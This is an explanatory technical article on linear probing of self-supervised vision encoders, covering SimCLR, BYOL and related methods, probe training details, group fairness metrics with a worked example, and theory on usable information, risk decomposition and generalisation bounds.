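# Linear evaluation of self-supervised representations: the protocol, what it measures, and its limits for fairness claims

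## How linear evaluation works and how group fairness is scored

Linear evaluation is a standard way to grade a neural network that has learned from unlabelled data. The network, called the encoder, turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers called the representation. A researcher freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on the representations of labelled examples, and reports the classifier's accuracy on held-out test examples as the encoder's score. Researchers also call the procedure linear probing and the classifier the head.

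The accuracy depends on the encoder, the head, the labelled data used to train the head and a few settings, although the evaluation is meant to grade only the encoder. This matters more when researchers use the same set-up to claim that one encoder is fairer than another. A group gap, the difference in a stated performance measure between two groups of people, exists only after a head has turned representations into decisions.

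### Training an encoder without labels

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled data, using a task built from the data itself. It is attractive because labels are often hard to obtain. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) uses microscope images of tumours, which take trained pathologists time to label, while hospitals routinely produce unlabelled slides. Most current self-supervised work on images uses contrastive training, self-distillation, masked reconstruction or a mixture of these.

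Contrastive training pulls together the representations of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart the representations of different images. The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. SimCLR makes two random "views" of each of N images by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. All 2N views go through the encoder f and then through a small extra network g, the projection head. For each matching pair (i, j) the training minimises

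$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(p_i,p_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(p_i,p_k)/\tau)}$$

where p = g(f(x)) is the projection of a view, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant, the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner out of all the other views in the batch. In other words, the loss is that of an ordinary classification problem whose labels come free. With a batch of 8,192 images, each matching pair competes against 16,382 wrong candidates.

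Self-distillation trains a network to predict what a slowly updated copy of itself outputs for another view of the same image. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a self-distillation method that uses no negative examples. An "online" network with weights θ learns by gradient descent to match a "target" network with weights ξ. After every step, the target moves slightly towards the online network through the update ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ, with m starting at 0.996. Both networks could settle on the same constant output for every image, which would make the prediction perfect but the representation useless. Grill and colleagues did not see this happen, and they hypothesize that the slow average and an extra prediction layer on the online network together prevent it. DINO, a related method, calls the two networks student and teacher and gives the student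 a smaller crop of the image.

Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the encoder, with the help of a decoder, to fill in what is missing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, give the objective in a compact form. With x_v for the visible part, x_h for the hidden part and D for the decoder, it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_h - D(f(x_v))\rVert^2 .$$

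Some methods combine features of more than one family. iBOT, for example, hides image patches, as masked methods do, but trains its student network to predict the teacher's representation of those patches instead of their pixels.

None of these objectives uses class labels, and success at the training task is a poor guide to how useful the representations are. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR with different temperatures. At τ = 0.05, the network picked the right partner 90.5% of the time, and a linear classifier on its representations reached 59.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. At τ = 0.1, the network picked the right partner less often, 87.8% of the time, but the classifier's accuracy rose to 64.4%. Representations therefore need a test separate from the training task, and linear evaluation became the usual one.

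### From representation to score

The representation of an input x is z = f(x), a vector of d numbers. For ResNet-50, the convolutional network long used as the standard for comparison, d is 2,048.

The same trained network can score very differently depending on which layer the linear classifier reads, so the researcher must choose one. SimCLR's loss acts on the projection g(z), but the evaluation reads z and discards g, because Chen and colleagues found that z scored more than 10 percentage points higher than g(z) under linear evaluation. They attribute this to the loss training g(z) to ignore whatever the random alterations change, which removes information about colour or orientation that a later task might need. To check this, they trained small classifiers to identify the alteration itself. A classifier reading z could tell which of four angles an image had been rotated by 67.6% of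 the time, compared with 25.6% for one reading g(z) and 25% for guessing.

The next step is pooling, because a convolutional network's last layers hold a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. Researchers usually average these into a single vector. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) averaged a 7 × 7 grid of 1,024-number vectors. They noted that an earlier study had fed its classifier an unpooled 3 × 3 grid, which could be an advantage. The weight counts support this, since with 1,000 classes the head needs about nine million weights for the unpooled version and about one million for the pooled one.

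Vision transformers cut an image into patches and carry one vector for each. They often add a "class token", an extra vector meant to summarise the whole image, which can also be used for evaluation. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) gives results for the class token alone and for the class token joined to the average of the other features.

Freezing means that no gradient from the labelled task reaches the encoder's weights. It need not mean that the encoder has finished training: Chen and colleagues obtained similar scores when they trained the linear classifier alongside the encoder and merely blocked the gradient between the two. There is a trap here, however. Many encoders contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature a by a mean μ and a variance σ²:

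$$\hat a = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where γ and β are learned weights and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode the layer takes μ and σ² from the current batch and also updates a stored average of them, its running statistics. In inference mode it uses the stored values and leaves them alone. A researcher who fixes the weights but forgets to switch modes has an encoder that goes on changing. Worse, the representation of one person's photograph then depends on whose photographs happen to share the batch. The protocol of Grill and colleagues rules this out explicitly, by keeping both the weights and the batch statistics fixed.

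What remains to train is the head. For K classes it has a weight matrix W with K rows and a vector b of K offsets, and it outputs a probability for each class:

$$P(y=k\mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz+b)_k = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top z+b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j^\top z+b_j)}$$

Here w_k is the k-th row of W. Training picks W and b to minimise the cross-entropy on n labelled examples, sometimes with a penalty on large weights:

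$$L(W,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i\mid x_i) + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that training a linear classifier is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In principle, two laboratories using the same representations, labels and penalty should reach the same loss. In practice, they stop after a fixed number of passes through the data, and how close they get to that loss depends on the learning rate (the step size).

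This is why linear evaluation needs a validation split. Grill and colleagues trained the head for 80 passes with each of five learning rates between 0.05 and 0.4, and compared the results on 10,009 images taken out of ImageNet's training set. They used only the best learning rate for the evaluation on the test images. (These test images are ImageNet's public "validation set", because the labels of the official test set are not public.) *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) similarly describes a probe that uses 50 labelled images per class, sets a tenth of them aside to choose λ from three candidates, and then refits the head on all 50,000. Published recipes differ on many such points. The main problem to watch for is choosing the setting on the same images used for the reported score, which makes the score slightly too high.

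The score itself is the share of m test examples for which the head's most probable class is the correct one:

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k\,(w_k^\top z_j+b_k)=y_j\right]$$

Papers call this top-1 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five most probable.

### Fine-tuning and nearest neighbours

Linear evaluation has two common alternatives, one with more training and one with none. Fine-tuning trains the encoder's weights together with the head on the labelled data. It usually gives higher accuracy, but much of that accuracy comes from the labels. Chen and colleagues tested a wide ResNet-50 on a collection of car photographs. A linear classifier on the frozen representation reached 60.0%, and fine-tuning the whole network raised this to 92.1%. The same architecture reached 91.3% when trained on the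 car labels from random weights, with no self-supervised stage. Self-supervised training therefore accounts for less than one point of the fine-tuned accuracy, which makes that accuracy almost useless for judging the self-supervised training on this dataset.

k-nearest-neighbour evaluation does away with the trained head. It labels a test example by the labels of the k training examples whose representations are closest to its own. It still has settings. *CODI* (2026), which introduces a method for training vision transformers, describes a weighted version that tries k = 10, 20, 100 and 200 and keeps the best result. Nearest-neighbour scores tend to run a few points below linear ones, and they do not always put encoders in the same order. In experiments by De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, an improved BYOL beat an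 improved MoCo v3 (another self-supervised method) by 69.5% to 68.7% on nearest neighbours and lost to it by 74.7% to 75.2% on linear evaluation. The margins are small, but the encoders were identical in both comparisons. Only the way of reading them had changed.

Another option is a head with a hidden layer, which can extract more information than a linear head. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on recorded speech, then used a linear classifier to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. Its accuracy was 64.6%. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy to 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained end to end on the labels. The representation therefore contained information that the linear head could not fully use.

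### Why researchers adopted it

The most obvious reason to use linear probing is that it is, as Ammeling and colleagues describe it, a fast and computationally efficient way to assess learned features. By contrast, the self-supervised training of a single BYOL ResNet-50 took about eight hours on 512 of Google's specialised processor cores. A linear head for 1,000 classes on top of such an encoder has 2,049,000 parameters, while the encoder has about 24 million. For a yes-or-no task, which is what most fairness studies use, the head has only 2,049 parameters, so it has little room to learn the task by itself if the representation is unhelpful.

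The procedure also leaves the encoder unchanged, so any number of heads can be trained on the same representation for different purposes. For example, a second linear classifier, trained on the same representations from the speech encoder that were used to classify speech sounds, identified which of 251 people was talking 97.4% of the time. Finally, the test can be applied however the encoder was produced. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) already calls linear classification a standard benchmark, and keeps the encoder fixed to assess the representation "in absolute terms". Chen and colleagues more carefully call test accuracy a proxy for the quality of the representation, though how good a proxy it is for other uses is still disputed.

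### A short history in scores

The linear test began as a diagnostic tool. In 2016 Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers, which they named probes, to every stage of networks that others had already trained with labels. They wanted to see how a single network gradually makes classes linearly separable, not to rank encoders. They compared the probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading without influencing the model. In a ResNet-50, the probes' error on ImageNet fell at almost every stage, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

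Linear evaluation soon came to be used mainly for ranking methods. Contrastive predictive coding (van den Oord et al., 2018) trained an encoder to predict the representations of lower parts of an image from those above. It reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 27.6% to 39.6% for earlier self-supervised tasks on a similar network. SimCLR and BYOL followed within months of each other in 2020, and scores rose quickly.

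| Year | Source | Method | Encoder | ImageNet top-1, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | van den Oord and colleagues | Contrastive predictive coding | ResNet-101 | 48.7% |
| 2020 | Chen and colleagues | SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.3% |
| 2020 | Chen and colleagues | SimCLR | ResNet-50, four times as wide | 76.5% |
| 2020 | Grill and colleagues | BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.3% |
| 2020 | Grill and colleagues | BYOL | ResNet-200, twice as wide | 79.6% |

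Grill and colleagues measured 1.4% accuracy for a ResNet-50 with random weights, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. When they trained a second network only to predict the random network's outputs, it reached 18.8%. This result was the starting point for BYOL.

SimCLR's 76.5% drew attention because it matched a ResNet-50 trained with labels, but SimCLR's encoder had 375 million parameters and the ResNet-50 had 24 million. A supervised network as wide as SimCLR's reached 78.3%. A year later, *Compressive Visual Representations* (Lee, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) nearly closed the gap between networks of the same size. It modified BYOL to discard more of the irrelevant information in an image, and reached 76.0% with a plain ResNet-50, against 76.5% for the supervised version.

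ResNet-50 results have improved little since then. In 2026, De Plaen and colleagues reached at most 75.7% with their own variants, although with far less training than the earlier records took. Progress has come from other architectures and from much more data. The usual reference point is now DINOv3, a self-distillation method from 2025. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), which compares vision models on ultrasound images, DINOv3's largest encoder has seven billion parameters and was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

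Even the small encoders in this family, which DINOv3's developers distilled from the large one, beat everything in the table. *CanViT* (2026) reports a linear score of 82.89% for one of the smallest, ViT-S+/16, on images of 512 × 512 pixels. This is the score of a small encoder, not the current record. The same paper reports 88.08% for this model on ImageNet-ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the same test images, so the change of labels alone accounts for the difference of about five points.

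### Measures of group fairness

Fairness studies usually reduce the task to a yes-or-no decision. With two classes, the softmax formula simplifies, and the head outputs "yes" whenever wᵀz + b is above zero, where w is now the difference between the two classes' weights and b is the difference between their offsets. Let Ŷ be the decision, Y the true label and A the group a person belongs to.

Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates. The share of people who receive a "yes" should not depend on the group, whatever their true labels:

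$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$$

Equal opportunity looks only at people whose true label is positive and asks for equal true-positive rates, that is, the same chance of being found:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=b)$$

Equalised odds adds the same demand for people whose true label is negative, so that false-positive rates must agree as well:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

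Real systems never satisfy these equations exactly, and studies report the size of the violation as a group gap. Worst-group accuracy works differently. It is the accuracy on the group for which accuracy is lowest:

$$\min_{g}\;P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=g)$$

All of these are properties of decisions, so they can change while the encoder stays the same. Raising the offset b makes the head select more people in both groups, which shifts selection rates, true-positive rates and false-positive rates, usually by different amounts in the two groups.

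### A worked example

Suppose a head on a frozen encoder has produced the following decisions for two groups of test subjects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 100 |
| True positives found | 360 of 400 | 14 of 20 |
| False alarms | 60 of 600 | 4 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 42% | 18% |

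Accuracy is the same for both groups, but the equal opportunity gap is 20 points. The classifier misses 30% of the people it should identify in Group B, compared with 10% in Group A. Selection rates differ by 24 points. Equalised odds covers both true positive rates, which differ by 20 points, and false positive rates, which differ by 5 points. Studies may report the larger gap or the average (12.5 points here), so it is worth checking which one a study uses.

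Accuracy hides the problem because of how it weighs the errors. If π is the share of true positives in a group, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

$$\mathrm{accuracy}=\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

Only one person in five in Group B is a positive, so the group's poor true-positive rate lowers its accuracy only a little, and a low false-positive rate on the other four offsets the loss. Group B's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.90, and Group A's is also 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.90.

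A similar formula, selection rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, splits the 24-point selection gap into two parts. With Group A's error rates, Group B's selection rate would be 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 26%. Eight of the 24 points therefore come from the head's different error rates, and the other 16 arise because positives are twice as common in Group A. When both groups have the same error rates, the remaining gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR)(π_A − π_B). This gap is zero only if the groups have equal shares of positives or the classifier selects positives and negatives at the same rate (TPR = FPR). An encoder can therefore look fair by equalised odds and unfair by demographic parity on the same test.

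Worst-group accuracy depends on how the researcher defines the groups. If the groups are A and B, it is 90%, which reveals no problem. Many studies instead cross group membership with the true label, which makes four groups here, with accuracies of 90% (positives in A), 90% (negatives in A), 70% (positives in B) and 95% (negatives in B). Worst-group accuracy is then 70%. Readers have to check which kind of group a paper uses before comparing its worst-group accuracy with other results.

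Group B's true-positive rate is based on only 20 people, so each person changes it by five points. If the head had correctly identified four more, the gap would have been zero. By Wilson's method for proportions, the 95% interval is about 48% to 85% for Group B (14 out of 20) and about 87% to 93% for Group A (360 out of 400). Combining the two by Newcombe's method gives an interval for the gap of about 4 to 42 points. There probably is a gap, but Group B's sample is too small to show whether it is trivial or enormous.

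Researchers are used to ImageNet scores, which are much more precise. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy near 75%, the same kind of interval is about 0.4 points either way, so a one-point difference between two encoders can be meaningful. Estimating a true-positive rate of 70% to within five points takes about 320 positives. Since one in five people in Group B is a positive, that means testing about 1,600 of them. Fairness audits are often about small groups, for which samples of this size are hardest to collect.

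Even these intervals are too narrow for a claim about an encoder, because they treat the trained head as fixed and cover only the variation from sampling test subjects. Chen and colleagues note that their own significance tests also ignore variation between training runs. A head trained on a different sample of labelled people would have a slightly different decision boundary. If that changed the decision for two or three of Group B's 20 positives, the reported gap would move by 10 or 15 percentage points.

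## What theory says a linear classifier's accuracy measures

More labelled data would make a linear head's accuracy vary less, but even with unlimited labels, that accuracy would measure only the information a linear rule can use. A representation can contain enough information to determine the right answer for every input, yet a linear head trained on it may do no better than chance.

### Usable information

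Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, misses this distinction because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. By a result called the data processing inequality, no function of an input X can have more mutual information with the label Y than X itself has:

$$I(f(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

Measured by mutual information, no encoder could improve on the raw pixels. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with enough computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's subject, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain version.

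Xu and colleagues therefore limit the observer to a set V of allowed prediction rules, the predictive family. Each rule f takes either an input x or no input, written ∅, and outputs a probability for each label. They then define

$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],\qquad H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid X)$$

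The first quantity is the lowest average log-loss that any rule in V can reach when it sees the input, and the second is the lowest without the input. Subtracting the first from the second gives the usable information, or V-information. The family V must allow a rule to ignore its input, which a linear head can do by setting its weights to zero, so usable information is never negative.

In linear evaluation, V is the set of softmax heads, and the log-loss is the cross-entropy used to train them. Usable information is then how much lower the log-loss is for the best linear head than for a constant guess at the class frequencies. With 1,000 equally common classes, the constant guess has a log-loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9, so usable information lies between 0 and 6.9.

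V-information equals mutual information when V contains every possible function, and it equals the variance that a linear regression explains when V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size. Enlarging V can only lower the log-loss, which is why van den Oord and colleagues' speech encoder looked better when they gave the head a hidden layer. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if V were unrestricted, any two representations connected by a one-to-one map would be equally useful. Comparing encoders this way therefore requires restricting the head, and linearity is a conventional choice.

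Small families also have a statistical advantage. Xu and colleagues prove that if log-probabilities stay between −B and B, an estimate from N examples differs from the true usable information by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise. It usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and it is larger for richer families.

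### The exclusive-or example

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and its points form four tight clusters of equal size at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The label is positive when z₁z₂ is positive, so diagonally opposite clusters share a label, as in the exclusive-or problem. The representation determines the label completely, so its mutual information with the label is one bit, the maximum for a balanced binary label.

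No linear rule gets all four corners right. It would need w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 to accept both positive corners, which together imply b > 0. It would also need w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 to reject both negative corners, which together imply b < 0. A linear rule can get three corners right. For example, "positive if z₁ + z₂ > 1" fails only at (−1, −1), so it has 75% accuracy.

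Logistic regression, the usual linear head for two classes, does not find that rule. With all weights at zero, it gives every example a probability of one half, for a log-loss of 0.693. The two positive corners make opposite contributions to each weight's gradient, as do the two negative corners, so the gradient is zero. Because the problem is convex, this is the best solution. The 75% rule has a higher loss (0.997 with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1) because it assigns a high probability to the wrong label at one corner. The usable information is therefore zero, and the trained head does no better than guessing.

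In a finite sample the clusters are rarely exactly equal, which makes the result close to arbitrary. One extra training example at (1, 1) shifts the weights towards a rule with 25% accuracy on balanced test data, while one fewer shifts them towards a rule with 75% accuracy.

Adding a third coordinate, z₃ = z₁z₂, raises the usable information from zero to one bit, even though z₃ is computed from the other two and adds no new information. A head that puts all its weight on z₃ gets 100% accuracy, and its log-loss approaches zero as the weight grows. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes features in general as creating no information but being able to make existing information more usable. A head with two hidden units could separate the classes without z₃ by computing |z₁ + z₂|, which is 2 at the positive corners and 0 at the negative ones.

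In the same example, two heads on the same encoder can have equal overall accuracy but opposite gaps between groups. Suppose z₁ records which of two groups a person belongs to. The rule "positive if z₁ + z₂ > 1" is right for everyone in the group with z₁ = 1 and for half of the other group. Its mirror image, "positive if z₁ + z₂ < −1", also has 75% accuracy but reverses the 50-point gap.

### When rescaling the features matters

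Multiplying every representation by an invertible matrix A doesn't change the best accuracy or cross-entropy a linear head can achieve, because a head with weights WA⁻¹ produces the same scores as before, (WA⁻¹)(Az) = Wz. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove this for classification error in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. They also show that, for a head without offsets, each example's representation can be multiplied by its own positive number without changing the predicted class, because this scales all the example's class scores equally.

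This no longer holds when training penalizes large weights or stops early. For example, suppose a regression head reads a single feature, scaled to have standard deviation s. The scale doesn't change the information the feature carries. With a penalty of strength λ, the head learns only a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the effect it would learn without the penalty. For λ = 0.1, that is 91% if s = 1 but only 9% if s = 0.1. Stopping early also shrinks the learned effect more when s is small. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η closes a fraction ηs² of the remaining distance to the optimum. With η = 0.1, after 80 steps almost none of the distance remains if s = 1, while 92% remains if s = 0.1.

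Self-supervised training often does not fix the scale of the representation. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows this for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the representation of one part of the data from that of another. If an encoder f and a predictor p reach zero loss, so do Af(x) and Ap(A⁻¹z) for any invertible A. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives exact solutions for linear encoders. Reconstruction fixes the encoder only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix, while joint-embedding methods, which match the representations of two views, fix it up to a rotation or reflection. The joint-embedding result is for a version that requires the outputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. A rotation is harmless because it changes neither the size of the classifier's weights nor the progress of gradient descent.

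Real encoders have less of this protection because evaluations usually use features from the layer before the projection head, where the training loss does not directly constrain their scale. Two encoders with the same usable information can therefore score differently with the same penalised linear classifier, which is one reason to normalise features first or tune the penalty separately for each encoder.

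### Splitting the error into four parts

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, divide the error of linear evaluation by its sources. Let Φ be the set of encoders that an architecture can represent, F the set of linear heads, A the self-supervised training method, U the unlabelled data and S the labelled data. They compare four error rates, each with one more handicap than the last:

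- $R_{\Phi,F}$ is the error of the best possible encoder and head of the given types.
- $R_{A,F}$ is the error when method A trains the encoder, with unlimited data for both encoder and head.
- $R_{A,S}$ is the error when the head has only the finite labelled data S.
- $R_{U,S}$ is the error when the encoder's data are finite as well. This is the error that linear evaluation reports.

The differences between successive rates add up to the reported error:

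$$R_{U,S}=\underbrace{R_{\Phi,F}}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R_{A,F}-R_{\Phi,F}}_{\text{usability}}+\underbrace{R_{A,S}-R_{A,F}}_{\text{probe generalisation}}+\underbrace{R_{U,S}-R_{A,S}}_{\text{encoder generalisation}}$$

Data is limited and retraining large encoders takes a lot of compute, so Dubois and colleagues keep one encoder, trained on ImageNet's training images, and change which images train and test the head. Their main step is to withhold 50,000 training images from the head. The encoder has already seen these images, so any extra error on them, compared with the images the head trained on, comes from the head's failure to generalise.

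The last column of the table gives an invented example. In it, a supervised network of the same architecture has 1% training error. The head has 10% error on its training images, 23% on the withheld images and 26% on the test images.

| Term | Estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Training error of a supervised network of the same architecture | 1 point |
| Representation usability | Head's training error minus the supervised network's | 9 points |
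| Probe generalisation | Error on withheld images minus the head's training error | 13 points |
| Encoder generalisation | Test error minus error on withheld images | 3 points |

The estimates are imperfect because training error tends to understate the error with unlimited data, and because the order in which the handicaps are added is partly a choice. When Dubois and colleagues swapped the order of the two generalisation terms, their results changed little.

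They applied the method to 169 encoders, which covered 28 training objectives, 20 architectures and seven years of research. For each encoder they tuned the head's settings, including the learning rate, the penalty and whether to use batch normalisation. Usability was the largest source of error in the early methods and fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, mostly because of contrastive learning. Since then, probe generalisation has been the largest source. Approximation error was negligible, and encoder generalisation error stayed small throughout.

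Even with more than a million labelled images, the main source of error in the better encoders was the head's finite training data. This error also depends on the representation, because some representations need far fewer labels than others. Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off between usability and probe generalisation, with two extreme cases. An encoder that gives every image the same representation is useless, but its head performs equally badly on training and test images, so it has no generalisation error. An encoder that gives every image its own separate coordinate lets the head fit the training labels perfectly but learn nothing about new images.

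The trade-off can reverse a ranking when the number of labels changes. Each pair of rows below compares two encoders, or two ways of reading one encoder. SwAV, MSN and MUGS are other self-supervised methods.

| Representation | Accuracy, all ImageNet labels | Accuracy, three labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| SwAV, wide ResNet-50 | 76% | 37% |
| MSN, large vision transformer | 74% | 63% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 35.9% |
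| MoCo-v3, ResNet-50 | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| MUGS, small vision transformer, 1,536 features | 77.3% | 49.6% |
| MUGS, same encoder, 384 features | 77.0% | 57.9% |

The last pair is the most informative because the encoder's weights are identical. Reading fewer features lowered accuracy by 0.3 points with all the labels but raised it by 8.3 points with three labels per class. Across the 169 encoders, more features generally improved usability but worsened probe generalisation. Some design choices avoided this trade-off. Vision transformers generalised better than ResNets without being less usable, and large projection heads during training improved usability and often generalisation.

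A formula based on the decomposition, with two fitted parameters and only the error components and the number of labels as inputs, explained 94% of the variance in accuracy at label counts left out of the fitting. The evidence about individual design choices is weaker, because Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the encoders themselves and took the rest from public collections, where many choices vary together.

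The main limitation for fairness research is that the head must be trained on images that were also used to train the encoder. Most fairness studies take a pretrained encoder and train a head on a new dataset, so they cannot use these estimates to break their error into parts.

### Why contrastive training can make classes linearly separable

HaoChen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training without labels produces representations in which a linear head can separate the classes. Their proof uses a graph in which every possible altered image is a point. The strength of the link between two points is the probability that a single random photograph produces both. Two crops of one dog photograph have a strong link, while a crop of a dog and a crop of a cat have almost none. Images of two very different dogs may still be connected through a long chain of similar images.

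Their loss is a close relative of SimCLR's:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

Here x and x⁺ are two altered copies of one image, and x⁻ is an altered copy of an independently chosen image. Minimising this loss recovers the leading k eigenvectors of the graph's normalised link matrix, up to changes that do not affect a linear head. These eigenvectors are the patterns that vary least between linked images. If linked images nearly always share a label, the labels also vary little across links, so a linear head can reproduce them closely with a weighted sum of the k patterns.

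The theorem bounds the error of the best linear head by

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}\right)$$

where the notation hides constants and logarithmic factors. The number α is the error of the best attempt to recover the label from an altered image. The number ρ measures how well connected each natural cluster is: if the graph has m clusters, any division into m + 1 parts must leave some part with at least a share ρ of its link weight leading outside. The representation needs more than 2m dimensions and at least twice as many as there are classes. The network must also be able to represent a perfect minimum of the loss, and training must find it.

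These conditions can be hard to meet. If ρ = 0.1, the ratio is 1% when α = 0.0001, but it rises to 100% when α = 0.01, and the bound then gives no guarantee. The theorem also applies to a classifier that takes a vote over an image's altered copies, whereas standard evaluation usually classifies one view of the image.

The most important condition in practice is a small α, which depends on the task as much as on the encoder. Chen and colleagues' alterations include strong colour distortion, which rarely makes a dog look like a cat but can easily make blond hair look brown. α may therefore be large for hair-colour classification even though the same encoder does well on ImageNet.

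More unlabelled data would not necessarily help. Van Assel and colleagues study a linear model in which each input has some useful components and some irrelevant noise, and the random alterations imitate that noise to a chosen degree. A supervised model learns to ignore the noise if the imitation is good enough or the model has enough data. A self-supervised model needs a sufficiently good imitation even with unlimited data, because it has no labels to indicate which components are useful. When the noise is strong, the imitation can be less accurate for joint-embedding methods than for reconstruction. In tests on images, the joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL were considerably more robust to severe corruption than MAE, a masked reconstruction method.

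### Why a simple head generalises

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, take a different approach. They assume nothing about how the self-supervised task relates to the labels, and they bound only the difference between training and test accuracy. Their argument relies on a second experiment, in which they replace a small share η of the training labels (usually 5%) with random ones and retrain the head. All accuracies still use the original labels. Let Train(η) be the accuracy on the whole training set after this change, and NTrain(η) the accuracy on the examples whose labels became wrong. Then

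$$\text{Train}-\text{Test}\le\underbrace{[\text{Train}-\text{Train}(\eta)]_+}_{\text{robustness gap}}+\underbrace{[\text{NTrain}(\eta)-\text{Test}]_+}_{\text{rationality gap}}+\underbrace{[\text{Train}(\eta)-\text{NTrain}(\eta)]_+}_{\text{memorisation gap}}$$

where the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. The robustness gap is the general damage from the wrong labels. The rationality gap is positive only if a wrong label for an image leads to better predictions than no label at all, which would be odd. The memorisation gap shows how far the head has learned the wrong labels by heart.

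The theorem concerns the memorisation gap. If C measures the complexity of the trained head and n is the number of training examples,

$$\text{memorisation gap}\le\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

The guarantee does not depend on the size of the encoder, so an encoder with billions of parameters has the same guarantee as a small one if their heads are equally simple.

The guarantee is only useful with a good estimate of C. Using the length of a full description of the head is valid, but it makes the bound too loose. At 16 bits for each of the 2,049 parameters of a yes-or-no head on a ResNet-50, with 50,000 examples and η = 5%, the bound exceeds 9, although no accuracy gap can exceed 1. Bansal and colleagues instead estimate from their noise experiments how strongly the head's predictions depend on the random labels. This gives a total bound as low as 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a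 set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, their bounds for two methods were 47 to 48 points, which still allows a very large drop between training and test accuracy.

No such theorem covers the rationality gap, and Bansal and colleagues show why it cannot be left out. Their example is an encoder that gives excellent representations to its own training images but outputs zeros for every other image. A linear head on top would have high training accuracy and little ability to memorise wrong labels, yet it would fail completely on new images, so the rationality gap would be very large. In their experiments on real encoders, the gap was usually small.

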